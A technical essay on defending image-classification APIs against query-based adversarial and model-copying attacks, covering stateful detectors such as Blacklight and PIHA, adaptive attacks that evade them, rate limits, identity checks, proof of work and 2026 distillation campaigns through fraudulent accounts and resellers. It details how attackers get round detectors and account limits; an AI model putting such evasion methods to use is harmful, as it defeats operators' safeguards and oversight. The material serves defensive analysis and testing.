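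The table compares these choices in three detectors. The earliest is from *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019), and the latest is from *PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023).

| Detector | Description of each image | Query store | Similarity measure | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Carlini and Wagner | 256 numbers from a neural network | One per account | Average distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries | Ban the account |
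| Blacklight | 50 hashes of image segments | One for all users | Hashes shared with the closest earlier query | Reject the query |
| PIHA | A string of bits describing colour patterns | One for all users | Bits that differ from the closest earlier query | Reject the query |

### A detector that watches each account

The obvious way to compare two images is to measure the L2 distance between their pixels, but an attacker can defeat this by rotating or shifting each image slightly. Chen, Carlini and Wagner instead trained a neural network to give an image and its altered copy nearly the same description. The training minimises

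‖*e*₁ − *e*₂‖² + max(0, *m*² − ‖*e*₃ − *e*₄‖²).

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ describe an image and its altered copy, and *e*₃ and *e*₄ describe two unrelated images. The first term pulls the matching pair together, while the second pushes the unrelated pair apart until their distance reaches *m*, which the team set to √10, or about 3.2. If two unrelated images are only 2 apart, the second term is 10 − 2² = 6, and at a distance of 4 it is zero.

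For every new query, the detector averages the distances to the 50 nearest earlier queries from the same account. The threshold is set so that 0.1 percent of the training images would raise an alarm if they arrived in random order.

They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes. Boundary Attack took an average of 14,720 queries to succeed and set off 288 alarms. The label-only version of NES took 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 alarms. Both averaged one alarm per 51 queries, so the detector banned each account almost as soon as the account had sent enough images to have 50 neighbours.

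That is a good result against an attack that uses thousands of queries, but attacks with fewer queries lead to proportionally fewer bans. Feng and colleagues later ran newer attacks against the same detector. SurFree, a label-only search, succeeded with an average of three accounts, and Square Attack with two. An attack that finishes in fewer than 50 queries can't trigger the detector.

The neural network makes disguises less useful. When an attacker substantially changed the brightness of every query, the detector raised an average of 481 alarms per successful attack, compared with 60 for a version that used the plain L2 distance between pixels. The best disguise tested came from a second neural network trained for the purpose, and it still set off an average of 97 alarms per successful attack.

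### Blacklight's fingerprints

Attackers can spread a search over many accounts, so Blacklight, a detector by Li, Shan and colleagues, compares each query with those of all users. Doing this pixel by pixel would be too slow, since comparing one image with a million others took them 23 minutes on a server. Blacklight instead reduces each image to a fingerprint of 50 numbers.

It first quantises the image, sorting the pixel values into bins 50 brightness steps wide, which removes most small changes. It then lays the values out in one long line and cuts the line into overlapping segments of 50 values, or 20 for very small images. A hash function turns each segment into a random-looking number, which is the same for identical segments but unrelated if even one value differs. The fingerprint is the 50 largest numbers, and the detector raises an alarm if more than 25 of them match those in any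 one stored fingerprint.

The procedure can be worked through by hand on a grey image of eight pixels. This example divides each brightness by 50, rounds down, and cuts the result into segments of three. It hashes each segment by reading it as a three-digit number, multiplying by 37 and taking the remainder after dividing by 101. The three largest hashes form the fingerprint, and two matches are enough to raise an alarm.

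For example, an attacker might start with an image with brightness values 12, 60, 130, 210, 180, 90, 30 and 204, and move every pixel up or down by 6 to get 18, 54, 136, 204, 186, 84, 36 and 198. Another customer sends an unrelated image with values 240, 235, 170, 20, 65, 15, 140 and 90.

| Image | After quantising | Hashes of the six segments | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 1 2 4 3 1 0 4 | 40, 43, 2, 90, 57, 10 | 90, 57, 43 |
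| Attacker's version | 0 1 2 4 3 1 0 3 | 40, 43, 2, 90, 57, 74 | 90, 74, 57 |
| Unrelated image | 4 4 3 0 1 0 2 1 | 29, 53, 27, 67, 37, 70 | 70, 67, 53 |

The attacker changed all eight pixels, but only the last one moved to a different bin, and it belongs to only one segment. That segment's new hash, 74, pushed 43 out of the fingerprint. The other two numbers still match, so the detector raises an alarm. The unrelated image shares no numbers with the other two.

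Anyone could reverse this toy hash. Blacklight uses a cryptographic hash and mixes in a secret number, called a salt, so an attacker can't predict which segments the fingerprint will include. A million fingerprints take up less than 2 gigabytes.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested five attacks on four classifiers, and the detector caught every attack. On ImageNet, the first alarm came after 2 to 7 queries on average, except for Boundary Attack, which took 48. When the service rejected every query that raised an alarm, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The service empties its store about once a day to save space, so an attacker could stop at each rejection and continue after the next reset. The fastest attack would then need about 1,092 resets, or three years.

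These attacks took hundreds or thousands of queries. In simulations of much more efficient versions that used only 10 queries each, the detector caught between 31 and 100 percent of attacks, depending on the type. Detection rates were lowest for label-only searches.

### PIHA's colour patterns

PIHA uses a perceptual hash, which gives similar images similar results, whereas a cryptographic hash shows only whether two segments match exactly. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. PIHA blurs the image slightly and keeps only the hue of each pixel, discarding how strong and how bright the colour is. It adds up the hues in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, then records as bits which neighbouring blocks have higher totals. By default, two images count as similar if at most about 5 percent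 of these bits differ.

Changing the brightness of the whole picture should therefore have little effect on the hash. But the method discards everything except hue, and grey pixels have no hue, so by this description all black-and-white images would get the same hash. A service that reads scanned documents would need a different feature extractor.

### Learning from rejections

Blacklight and PIHA both reject suspicious queries, so an attacker can see whether the last image was too close to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues realised that an attacker could use the detector as a second oracle to learn how far apart to space the queries, and they adapted six attacks to do this. Against each of the four detectors they studied, at least one adapted attack succeeded on 99 percent or more of inputs. They summarise the change as a rise in attack success from almost 0 to almost 100 percent.

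The summary fits Blacklight best. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the six attacks. The IIoT-SDA detector protects a malware classifier instead of an image service.

| Detector and data | Ordinary attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, ImageNet | 0% | 38–100% |
| PIHA, ImageNet | 0–28% | 46–100% |
| IIoT-SDA, malware | 0–91% | 30–100% |

The fourth detector, by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, bans accounts instead of rejecting queries, so the team ran the ordinary attacks from several accounts.

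Evading Blacklight costs the attacker little. On CIFAR-10, NES needed about 1,500 queries instead of 900, which adds less than a dollar at typical API prices. The largest increase was for HopSkipJump on ImageNet, at about $18 per image.

Making the detector more sensitive didn't help much either. Feng and colleagues loosened Blacklight's definition of a match so that less similar images would also raise an alarm. The false alarm rate on a million small photographs rose from 0.2 to 0.9 percent, and every adaptive attack still succeeded more than 63 percent of the time. Against versions that replaced the fingerprint with one of two widely used perceptual hashes, NES succeeded 96 and 99 percent of the time.

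An operator can try to make its reactions less informative. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest delaying each ban until the account reaches a later query count, so that the attacker can't tell which image caused it. Under one of their schedules, the delay would give an attacker at most 10 percent more queries per account. Li, Shan and colleagues considered sending misleading answers instead of rejections, but decided against it because such answers take more computation and the service might accidentally give the attacker a correct one.

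### More detection means more false alarms

Hooda and colleagues showed that any threshold trades missed attacks against false alarms. In their simplest model, applied to an image with one pixel, the feature extractor rounds the pixel to the nearest whole number, and the detector raises an alarm when two queries round to the same number. Innocent images cluster around different whole numbers, and a false alarm happens when one of them rounds to its neighbour's number.

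The attacker takes an innocent image and adds random noise. If *p* is the probability that the noise moves the pixel by more than half a unit, then

detection rate ≤ 1 − *p* × (1 − false-alarm rate).

With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the ceiling on detection depends almost entirely on how much noise the attacker adds:

| Typical size of the noise | *p* | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
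| 0.25 | 4.6% | 95.5% |
| 0.5 | 31.7% | 68.6% |
| 1 | 61.7% | 38.9% |

Accepting ten times as many false alarms would raise the middle figure only from 68.6 to 71.4 percent.

Exact matching gets worse as images get larger. With ten pixels and noise of 0.25, all ten stay within half a unit only 63 percent of the time, which is why Blacklight requires only half of the fingerprint to match. Hooda and colleagues extend their formula to images with many pixels, but it becomes so loose that it does not rule out nearly perfect detection. Their experiments are better evidence. They measured false alarms on up to a million photographs for both Blacklight and PIHA, and catching more attacks always meant more false alarms with either detector. On ImageNet, both detectors performed poorly once the noise exceeded 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6 brightness steps.

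The extra noise also hinders the attacker, because images that are further apart give a worse estimate of the gradient, so each step of the search makes less progress. But the adaptive attacks on Blacklight and PIHA show that attackers can often succeed despite this.

### Looking at the whole sequence

Newer detectors try to catch attackers who make each query just different enough from the last to avoid being flagged. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links every query to the most similar earlier one and studies the resulting network. An attacker's queries form a branching tree, because the attacker tries many variations of one image, moves to a better image and varies that. Innocent queries form scattered clumps. With a false-alarm rate of 0.04 percent, this detector limited the adaptive attack to a 4.08 percent success rate, compared with 77.63 percent against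 Blacklight and 87.72 percent against PIHA. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports detecting six adaptive attacks within three queries on average and reducing their success rate to zero.

Both teams tested their detectors against the 2023 attack and some variations they devised. Blacklight had also stopped every attack its designers tried, but someone later designed an attack that got past it.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) added a different kind of evidence, the order of the classifier's scores. The first of the detector's two stages collects similar queries, much as Blacklight does, but quantises the pixels partly at random. Lee, Fang and Chang had found that an attacker could make two images that look alike to a person but have unrelated Blacklight fingerprints. The hidden randomness makes this harder.

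Once a group contains at least 15 similar queries, the detector examines the score each image received for the first image's label. An attacker who is making progress pushes this score down, so each score depends on the ones before it. Lee and colleagues expect the scores of innocent but similar images, such as frames from a security camera, to rise and fall without a trend.

They look for a trend with the Ljung-Box test, a standard test for serial correlation, which means that values in a sequence depend on earlier ones. In its simplest form, the test compares each score only with the next:

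*Q* = *n*(*n* + 2) × *ρ*² / (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of scores and *ρ* is the correlation between neighbouring scores. *ρ* is calculated by multiplying each score's difference from the average by the next score's difference, adding up the products and dividing by the sum of the squared differences. The full test adds similar terms for scores two or more places apart.

If six scores fall steadily from 0.9 to 0.4, *ρ* is 0.5 and *Q* is 2.4. A sequence with no serial correlation would produce a *Q* that large about 12 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence of an attack. If 15 scores fall just as steadily, *ρ* is 0.8 and *Q* is 11.7, a value that uncorrelated sequences would reach less than once in a thousand times. The detector's cut-off is 2.5 percent, so it would raise an alarm only for the longer sequence.

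The operator can run this test even if the API returns only labels, because the detector uses the scores inside the service.

### What the 2026 results mean

Lee and colleagues mixed the first 50 queries of each attack with thousands of innocent photographs and camera images. These are the averages over five attacks on an ImageNet classifier:

| Detector | Detection rate | "False positive rate" |
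|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Blacklight, retuned | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Two-stage detector | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The false positive rate in the last column is the share of alarms that came from innocent queries, whereas the term normally means the share of innocent queries that raise an alarm. Suppose a stream contains 7,000 innocent queries and 50 attack queries, and the detector raises alarms for all 50 attack queries and three innocent ones. The paper's rate would be 3 out of 53, or about 6 percent, while the usual rate would be 3 out of 7,000, or about 0.04 percent. The paper's rate also depends on how common attacks are, so the 6 percent would not apply to a service where they are rarer.

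(The paper defines its detection rate as a share of alarms as well. But then the two columns would have to add up to one, so it probably means the share of attack queries that the detector caught.)

A separate test applied the ordinary definition to sequences of 50 images. On ImageNet, Blacklight with its default settings raised an alarm for 96 of 100 sequences of successive camera frames, 76 of 100 sequences made by adding noise to one picture, and 18 of 100 sequences of random photographs. The two-stage detector raised no alarms for these sequences and still detected all 100 attacks.

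Blacklight had done far better in earlier tests. Its designers reported false alarms for fewer than 0.1 percent of images, and *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on adversarial examples, found none on its test sets. But research datasets consist mostly of distinct photographs. Blacklight would also reject the second copy of a popular meme on a forum, because identical images have identical fingerprints. An operator should therefore measure false alarms on its own traffic.

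The camera results may make the new detector look somewhat better than it is. In the main test, the researchers shuffled the camera images, which would remove any trend in their scores. A separate test used frames in order, but only 100 such sequences. Scores could easily drift for an hour when a camera films a street at dusk, or when it films a person walking closer.

The evidence on adaptive attacks is weaker still. Lee and colleagues tested the 2023 attack on 20 images from each collection and report that it never succeeded against their similarity check. In their tests it also never succeeded against default Blacklight on CIFAR-10, although Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82 and 98 percent for the same two searches. The version Lee and colleagues used therefore seems to have been weaker, at least on CIFAR-10, so their tests may also understate the danger to their own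 detector.

### Too few queries to notice

On ImageNet, the two-stage detector took an average of 45 queries to identify an attack, and its score test can't begin until it has 15 similar queries. DPAttack, the newest label-only search, needed about 10 to 20 queries on commercial labelling services, so the attacker would usually have finished before the detector raised an alarm.

Nobody appears to have tested the two together. Lee and colleagues used Boundary Attack, two forms of HopSkipJump, Square Attack and SimBA, another score-based search. Liu and colleagues tested DPAttack only against Blacklight with its default settings, on a laboratory classifier. Blacklight caught the ordinary version of DPAttack in about 77 percent of attempts, typically after 16 to 20 queries. It never caught a randomised version, which succeeded on 41 to 43 percent of images within 100 queries.

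The comparison isn't entirely fair to the detector, because its 45 queries come from a laboratory test, while DPAttack's 10 to 20 come from services whose top label may change easily. Against a content filter or an adversarially trained classifier, the attacker would probably need more queries, which would give the detector more to analyze. The detector also needed only 20 queries on CIFAR-10.

Detecting an attack after it succeeds can also be useful. A forum that discovers an attack ten minutes after the image got through can still remove the image and check what else the account posted. A company that sells image labels gains less, because the attacker already has the finished image and may plan to use it somewhere else.

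### Ten attacks among a million sequences

Even a detector that catches every attack can be useless if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million sequences of queries a day, ten of which are attacks, and its detector has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The detector will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day and catch at most ten attacks, so at most about one alarm in a thousand is real. If a moderator takes two minutes to check each alarm, the service needs more than 40 people working full time to find those ten attacks.

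In general, if *N* is the number of sequences, *A* the number of attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *Ad* / [*Ad* + (*N* − *A*)*f*].

The table applies this to the same service, with a detector that catches all ten attacks.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
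| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.04% | 400 | 2.4% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

Published tests are too small to show that a detector achieves the false-alarm rate in the last row. The two-stage detector raised no false alarms on 300 innocent ImageNet sequences, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1 percent would also raise none about one time in 20. To show that the rate is below 0.001 percent, an operator would need about 300,000 innocent sequences without a false alarm. A busy service has that many sequences, but someone would have to verify that they are innocent.

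The score test's cut-off also limits what the detector can achieve. With a cut-off of 2.5 percent, about one in 40 groups of similar images with no real trend will fall below it by chance. If 40,000 of the million daily sequences come from cameras and similar sources, these alone could produce 1,000 false alarms a day.

Requiring a second alarm before acting helps only if the two alarms are independent. If they are, and each check has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the second check would reduce 10,000 false alarms to 100. But a customer whose camera set off the detector on Monday will probably set it off again on Tuesday, so repeated alarms from the same detector are weak evidence that the customer is an attacker.

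Base rates should therefore influence how a service responds to an alarm, as well as the threshold for raising one. When only one alarm in a thousand is real, banning accounts automatically would punish 999 customers for every attacker. Li, Shan and colleagues chose to reject individual queries partly because a mistaken rejection does little harm, though each rejection also gives an attacker information. Holding a forum post for review reveals less, since the attacker doesn't immediately learn why the post is missing.

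### Attacks that leave no such trace

Stateful detection works only if the attacker searches for an adversarial image by querying the service. In a transfer attack, the service receives only the finished image. Chen, Carlini and Wagner say their method can't detect this, and they suggest combining it with adversarial training. Blacklight might flag the second of several altered versions of the same picture, but it won't flag an attacker who tries five different pictures.

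Knockoff Nets copies a model by querying it with unrelated photographs, which produces no near-duplicates for the service to detect. Someone who uses the API to solve CAPTCHAs has no reason to send near-duplicates either, because the nine pictures in one test are different photographs and the next test brings new ones. If a website reuses its pictures, the service may see exact repeats, but it would also see those when several customers upload the same popular image. The CAPTCHA's instruction or layout is a better sign of this use than the history of queries.

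## Controlling who may query, how fast and at what price

Fees, limits and identity checks apply to every query, whatever the image shows, so they can also affect the copying and CAPTCHA solving that stateful detection misses. In the cost formula, every query has a base cost and each flagged query also incurs a penalty. The table shows what each measure adds.

| Measure | Effect on the attacker's cost | Usual way around it |
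|---|---|---|
| Fee | Raises the base cost of every query | Attacks that need fewer queries |
| Rate limit or daily quota | Adds waiting time, or the price of more accounts | More accounts |
| Identity check | Raises the price of each account | Borrowed identities, shared accounts |
| Approval for a sensitive function | Adds work before the first query | Resellers, other models |
| Account suspension | Raises the penalty for a flagged query, if flags trigger it | Replacement accounts |
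| Proof of work | Raises the base cost in computing time | Images that resemble ordinary traffic |

### What an ordinary quota allows

Google Cloud lets each project send 1,800 images a minute to its label detector. The quota counts images, so sending up to 16 in one request doesn't get around it. *Distributed Black-box Attack* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) puts the price of Google's service at around $1 per thousand requests. At that price, a customer who used the whole quota for a day would send 2.6 million images and pay about $2,600.

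Google's rate limit is far higher than an attacker needs. Knockoff Nets copied classifiers with 60,000 queries, which would take 33 minutes at that limit. DPAttack's successful attacks on Google took a median of 21 queries, so one minute's quota covers about 85 images, at two cents each. In 2019, *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* reported a targeted attack on Google's service that took about 400 queries and cost about 40 cents, and named low prices as one reason such attacks were a widespread threat. A year later, *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* described a transfer attack that used two queries per image.

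Google says its quotas keep the service fair and prevent overload, and doesn't present them as a defence against these attacks. Customers can ask Google to review a request for a higher quota, or set lower ones for their own users. Lower quotas are useful to a company that sends its users' pictures to Google, because otherwise one user could run an attack's queries at the company's expense.

Raising the fee would probably drive away honest high-volume customers long before it drove away attackers. A tenfold increase would raise the cost of a DPAttack image from 2 to 21 cents and the cost of a copy made with 60,000 queries from $60 to $600. An honest customer with a million images a month would pay $10,000 instead of $1,000.

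### Time as a separate limit

A laboratory classifier can answer more than 100 queries a second, but Wu and colleagues found that a cloud API typically takes 0.5 to 2 seconds per query. An attacker who waits for each answer before sending the next image therefore sends at most 120 queries a minute, well below Google's limit. The table converts some of the query counts given earlier into waiting time.

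| Attack | Median queries | Time, one query after another |
|---|---|---|
| DPAttack, on Google | 21 | 10 to 42 seconds |
| RayS, laboratory | 328 | 3 to 11 minutes |
| HopSkipJump, laboratory | 3,591 | 30 minutes to 2 hours |
| NES with labels only, laboratory | 2.7 million | 2 to 9 weeks |

Wu and colleagues measured how much of this waiting an attacker can avoid. They built their own image-labelling service on Microsoft's cloud, with a load balancer that spread queries over several machines, and ran three attacks with at most 1,000 queries per image. Testing 100 images took 120 hours.

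In horizontal distribution, the attacker works on many images at once and sends one query for each, without changing the search itself. This cut the total time by a factor of five on average, with little effect on the success rate or the number of queries. The time saved depends on how many machines the service runs, so a service that adds machines automatically to handle more traffic also speeds up the attack.

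Vertical distribution sends several queries for the same image at once, which requires a redesigned search. The redesigned Square Attack tries a batch of coloured squares together and keeps every one that helps. In the examples shown, all three attacks made faster progress this way. HopSkipJump can send all the queries for one slope estimate together, but each step of a binary search depends on the previous answer.

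Neither method reduces the fee, because the attacker still sends about the same number of queries. Waiting time alone is a weak limit, though a strict rate limit can give a detector or a moderator time to act. If a forum allows ten uploads an hour per account, RayS needs about 33 hours for one image and DPAttack needs about two.

### What happens when accounts are cheap

Per-account limits assume that accounts are hard to get. If an attacker has *A* accounts and each may send *L* queries a day, the attacker can send *A* × *L* queries a day. Here is how long a 60,000-query copy takes with a limit of 100 queries a day, using the $7 account price assumed earlier:

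| Accounts | Queries per day | Days needed | Price of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 600 | $7 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 60 | $70 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 6 | $700 |
| 600 | 60,000 | 1 | $4,200 |

An impatient attacker pays more, but a patient one pays very little. The operator can change that by closing attackers' accounts quickly. If an account costs *p* and survives for *D* days, it adds

*p* / (*L* × *D*)

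to the base cost of each query. An account that lasts 30 days adds about a quarter of a cent per query, or $140 for the whole copy. If the operator closes it after one day, it adds 7 cents per query, and the copy costs $4,200 in accounts however patient the attacker is. An identity check that raised the price of an account to $50 would bring the two totals to $1,000 and $30,000. The limit, the check and the suspension multiply one another's effect, so an operator who has only one of them gets little from it.

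Evasion is much less sensitive to all this. An account that lasts a single day still covers four DPAttack images, at $1.75 each.

An operator can also limit all unverified accounts together. *GateDrain* (2026) tested this against a different attack, in which altered images make a small on-device model unsure, so that it passes them to a larger cloud model and the cloud model is overloaded. The defence gives each source an allowance that refills at a steady rate, adds a shared allowance for all untrusted work, and reserves some capacity for trusted users. The attackers spread their traffic over more identities, kept each one just under its limit, or alternated bursts with pauses. Past a certain volume, none of these tactics gained them a larger share of the cloud model or made honest users wait longer.

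The same design should slow down copying, but honest new users share the allowance with the attacker and may find it used up. It would do almost nothing against an evasion attack that needs only 20 queries, because any allowance large enough for real customers would permit that many.

### Organised multi-account abuse in 2026

The best evidence on large account networks comes from companies that sell language models, which call this kind of copying "distillation". In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an attacker could collect in a week under the 100-a-day limit above.

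The number of exchanges per account varied widely around this average. Anthropic attributes 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, which used "hundreds" of accounts, so those accounts averaged at least 3,400 each. Anthropic lists computer vision among Moonshot's targets, but most of the copying concerned reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. No comparable count seems to exist for an image-labelling service.

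The companies reached Claude through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, which makes each account look more ordinary. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic found the campaigns partly through shared payment methods, matching patterns and coordinated timing across accounts. A per-account limit would not reveal any of these signs.

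The NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) describes the same market. Buyers use proxies known as "transfer stations", share premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. The advisory recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person would produce. Markovic's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026) reports on servers that hide users' identities from AI providers. Its headline gives a figure of 80,000 and its page summary gives "over 10,800", presumably because they count different things.

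Providers have responded with mass bans. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on that statement, OpenAI bans whole networks of linked accounts, sometimes tens of thousands of accounts in a week. Replacing 10,000 accounts at $7 each would cost $70,000, which might deter someone copying a small classifier but probably not a company that wants the abilities of a leading model. In December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Google DeepMind was also banning suspicious accounts.

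The evidence that such networks exist is stronger than the evidence about who runs them. OpenAI linked part of a campaign that began in July to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, but they rest on IP addresses and request data that outsiders can't check. Both companies also cite the copying in support of export controls on their competitors.

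### Identity checks and approval

Some providers restrict particular functions instead of the whole service. Microsoft requires customers to register before they can use its face service to identify people or verify that two pictures show the same person. It also requires registration for celebrity recognition. Only customers whose accounts Microsoft manages directly are eligible, and only for certain uses. A decision usually takes 5 to 10 business days. Microsoft also bans the use of its face recognition by or for US police departments.

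When Microsoft introduced the approval process in 2022, it gave existing customers a year to apply. The process's stated aims were responsible use and benefit to society, so it wasn't designed to stop adversarial examples. It still makes an attack harder, because an attacker would need a believable organisation and purpose before sending one query, and couldn't easily replace a banned account. Google's default quota for celebrity recognition is zero requests a minute, which has a similar effect.

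OpenAI checks identity for some of its products and models. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says that a customer may have to verify a business, a person or both. Business verification requires the organisation's legal name, address and tax identifier. According to a reply in *My API key test Null because I can’t validate org*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, verification can fail if the identity document has already verified another organisation in the past 90 days. If OpenAI enforces this, someone who wants 600 verified organisations within 90 days needs 600 documents. Buying or borrowing that many is possible, but much harder than creating 600 email addresses.

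Identity verification protects only the models that require it. OpenAI customers who fail the check can still use its other models, and so could an attacker. Sharing a verified account also defeats the check, because the provider verifies only the person who opened the account, not everyone who sends queries through it.

### Usage rules, refusals and enforcement

Usage rules give a provider grounds to close an account, but they don't block queries. Rules against copying have the clearest record of enforcement. Anthropic, for example, says the copying campaigns violated its terms of service and regional restrictions, and it has banned accounts for this.

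The documented measure against CAPTCHA solving is OpenAI's technical block. It can't be complete, because *COGNITION* reports that GPT-5 still answered many kinds of CAPTCHA. The paper gives how often the model was right but not how often it refused. A provider could measure its own model's refusal rate by sending it a few hundred CAPTCHAs and an equal number of innocent pictures that look similar, such as grids of holiday photographs, and counting refusals in both groups. The innocent pictures are needed because an overcautious filter would also refuse honest customers.

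Robustness testing is the least settled of the three. A researcher who runs RayS against a commercial API sends the same queries as an attacker and may breach the provider's terms. A provider that wants reports of weaknesses could publish a rule allowing researchers to test their own images from a registered account, up to a fixed number of queries. Testing 200 images with up to 500 queries each would take at most 100,000 queries, which would cost about $100 at the assumed fee.

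### Proof of work that depends on the query

A provider can also require customers to spend computing time on their queries. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it receives each batch of answers. The computer must find a piece of text that, when added to a string from the server and hashed, gives a result starting with *k* zero bits. The only way to find it is to keep guessing, which takes 2^*k* attempts on average, so each extra zero bit doubles the work. With *k* = 20, the customer's computer needs about a million attempts, while the server can check the solution with a single hash.

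The provider adjusts *k* to how much the customer's queries reveal about the model. It trains a group of separate classifiers, 50 in one experiment, that vote on each image. If 49 of the 50 agree, the answer reveals little about the training data. A vote of 26 to 24 reveals more, so it adds more to the customer's running total of revealed information. The provider compares this total with an ordinary customer's expected total after the same number of queries. The required work grows exponentially with the difference, doubling for about every 93 units with the team's setting.

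These are the results for CIFAR-10, the collection of very small photographs:

| Images sent | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer's | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 66% |
| Photographs from another collection (Knockoff Nets) | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 88% |
| Artificial images only | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87% |
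| Images like the training data, plus unlabelled ones (MixMatch) | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 92% |

Dziedzic and colleagues report that their defence increases query time up to twofold for honest users and more than a hundredfold for most attackers. In their detailed results, honest users' time rose by only 3 to 23 percent, but the slowdown for attackers exceeded a hundredfold in only 8 of 20 runs, reaching 289-fold in one. The defence barely slowed MixMatch, which produced the most accurate CIFAR-10 copy, because an attacker who has realistic images looks just like a customer.

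The puzzles also add little to an attacker's bill. At an assumed 5 cents per hour of processor time, the 24 hours of puzzles in the second row cost $1.20, compared with $30 in API fees for the same queries. The main obstacle is the delay, which an attacker can shorten by splitting the work over several accounts. Splitting also keeps each account's total low, so the puzzles stay easy. To prevent this, Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting each puzzle's difficulty from the individual query, but they left testing to future work.

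The puzzle-based defence also assumes that honest customers send images like those the model was trained on. A customer of a general labelling service who uploads X-rays or old engravings might get puzzles meant for someone trying to steal the model.

### Who bears the burden

Supporters of stricter access can argue that account checks burden attackers more than honest customers, because someone who needs hundreds of accounts must pass each check hundreds of times, while an honest customer passes it once. Checks also make bans last longer, and linked identities help a provider trace a whole network from one account.

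A check that goes wrong can still shut out an honest customer. In another thread on OpenAI's forum, *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a customer whose verification had failed had the right documents ready but learned that OpenAI allowed no second attempt and that support staff couldn't reset the check. Microsoft's rule excludes any developer too small to have a managed account. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because attackers exploited them most often. Students and independent researchers would use these same accounts, and much of what operators know about attacks on commercial vision APIs comes from outside researchers who bought access.

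The security gained from this burden depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who solves CAPTCHAs can switch to local models that cost almost nothing to run, so a strict identity check mostly inconveniences honest customers. Someone preparing a transfer attack can often use public encoders and needs the real service only for the final image. But an attacker who wants to copy one company's model has to obtain that model's answers, which no open-weight model can provide. Strict checks are easiest to justify against such copying and for functions such as face identification, where a single successful query can harm someone.

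For an ordinary labelling service, a provider could give new customers a small shared allowance and ask for identification only when they want more. Someone collecting 60,000 answers would then have to identify themselves or wait, but a student with 500 pictures would not.

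## Testing the defended service

The owner of a service with a hardened classifier, a detector and limits on new accounts has to test the service by attacking all these defences together. The published results for each defence can't simply be added up, because defences can interfere with one another. For example, random noise on the input also disturbs the scores that the newest stateful detector checks for a trend.

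### Permission and disclosure

The owner of a service can test it or, preferably, an isolated copy. Anyone else needs consent from whoever runs the system. A forum that buys its filter from a vendor can invite researchers to attack its upload page, but it can't authorise them to attack the vendor's API.

HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, offers a standard form of consent for AI research. Organisations that adopt it promise to treat good-faith research as authorised, to take no legal action over it and to waive some restrictive terms of service. They also promise to support researchers if a third party pursues a claim. These promises cover only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls.

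Researchers without such a promise have patchy legal protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. The policy says that breaking an access restriction in a website's terms of service isn't enough for a federal charge. The law firm WSGR warns in its alert *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022) that civil liability may remain, so a company might still sue. HackerOne's chief legal officer says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

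Britain plans a narrower legal defence. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* (May 2026) reports that it would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems, by British nationals with an accreditation that about 300 people hold. They would have to stop as soon as they found a weakness, so they could not continue past the first successful attack to measure a success rate.

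The test images should be harmless. Debenedetti and colleagues used a subset of ImageNet that an adult-content classifier labels as unsafe with high confidence, rather than collecting new pornographic images. They say this reduces the potential harm without eliminating it. They also built a toy filter that blocked dogs. A dog filter lets a tester practise evasion without handling pornographic images, though the results may not carry over to a real filter.

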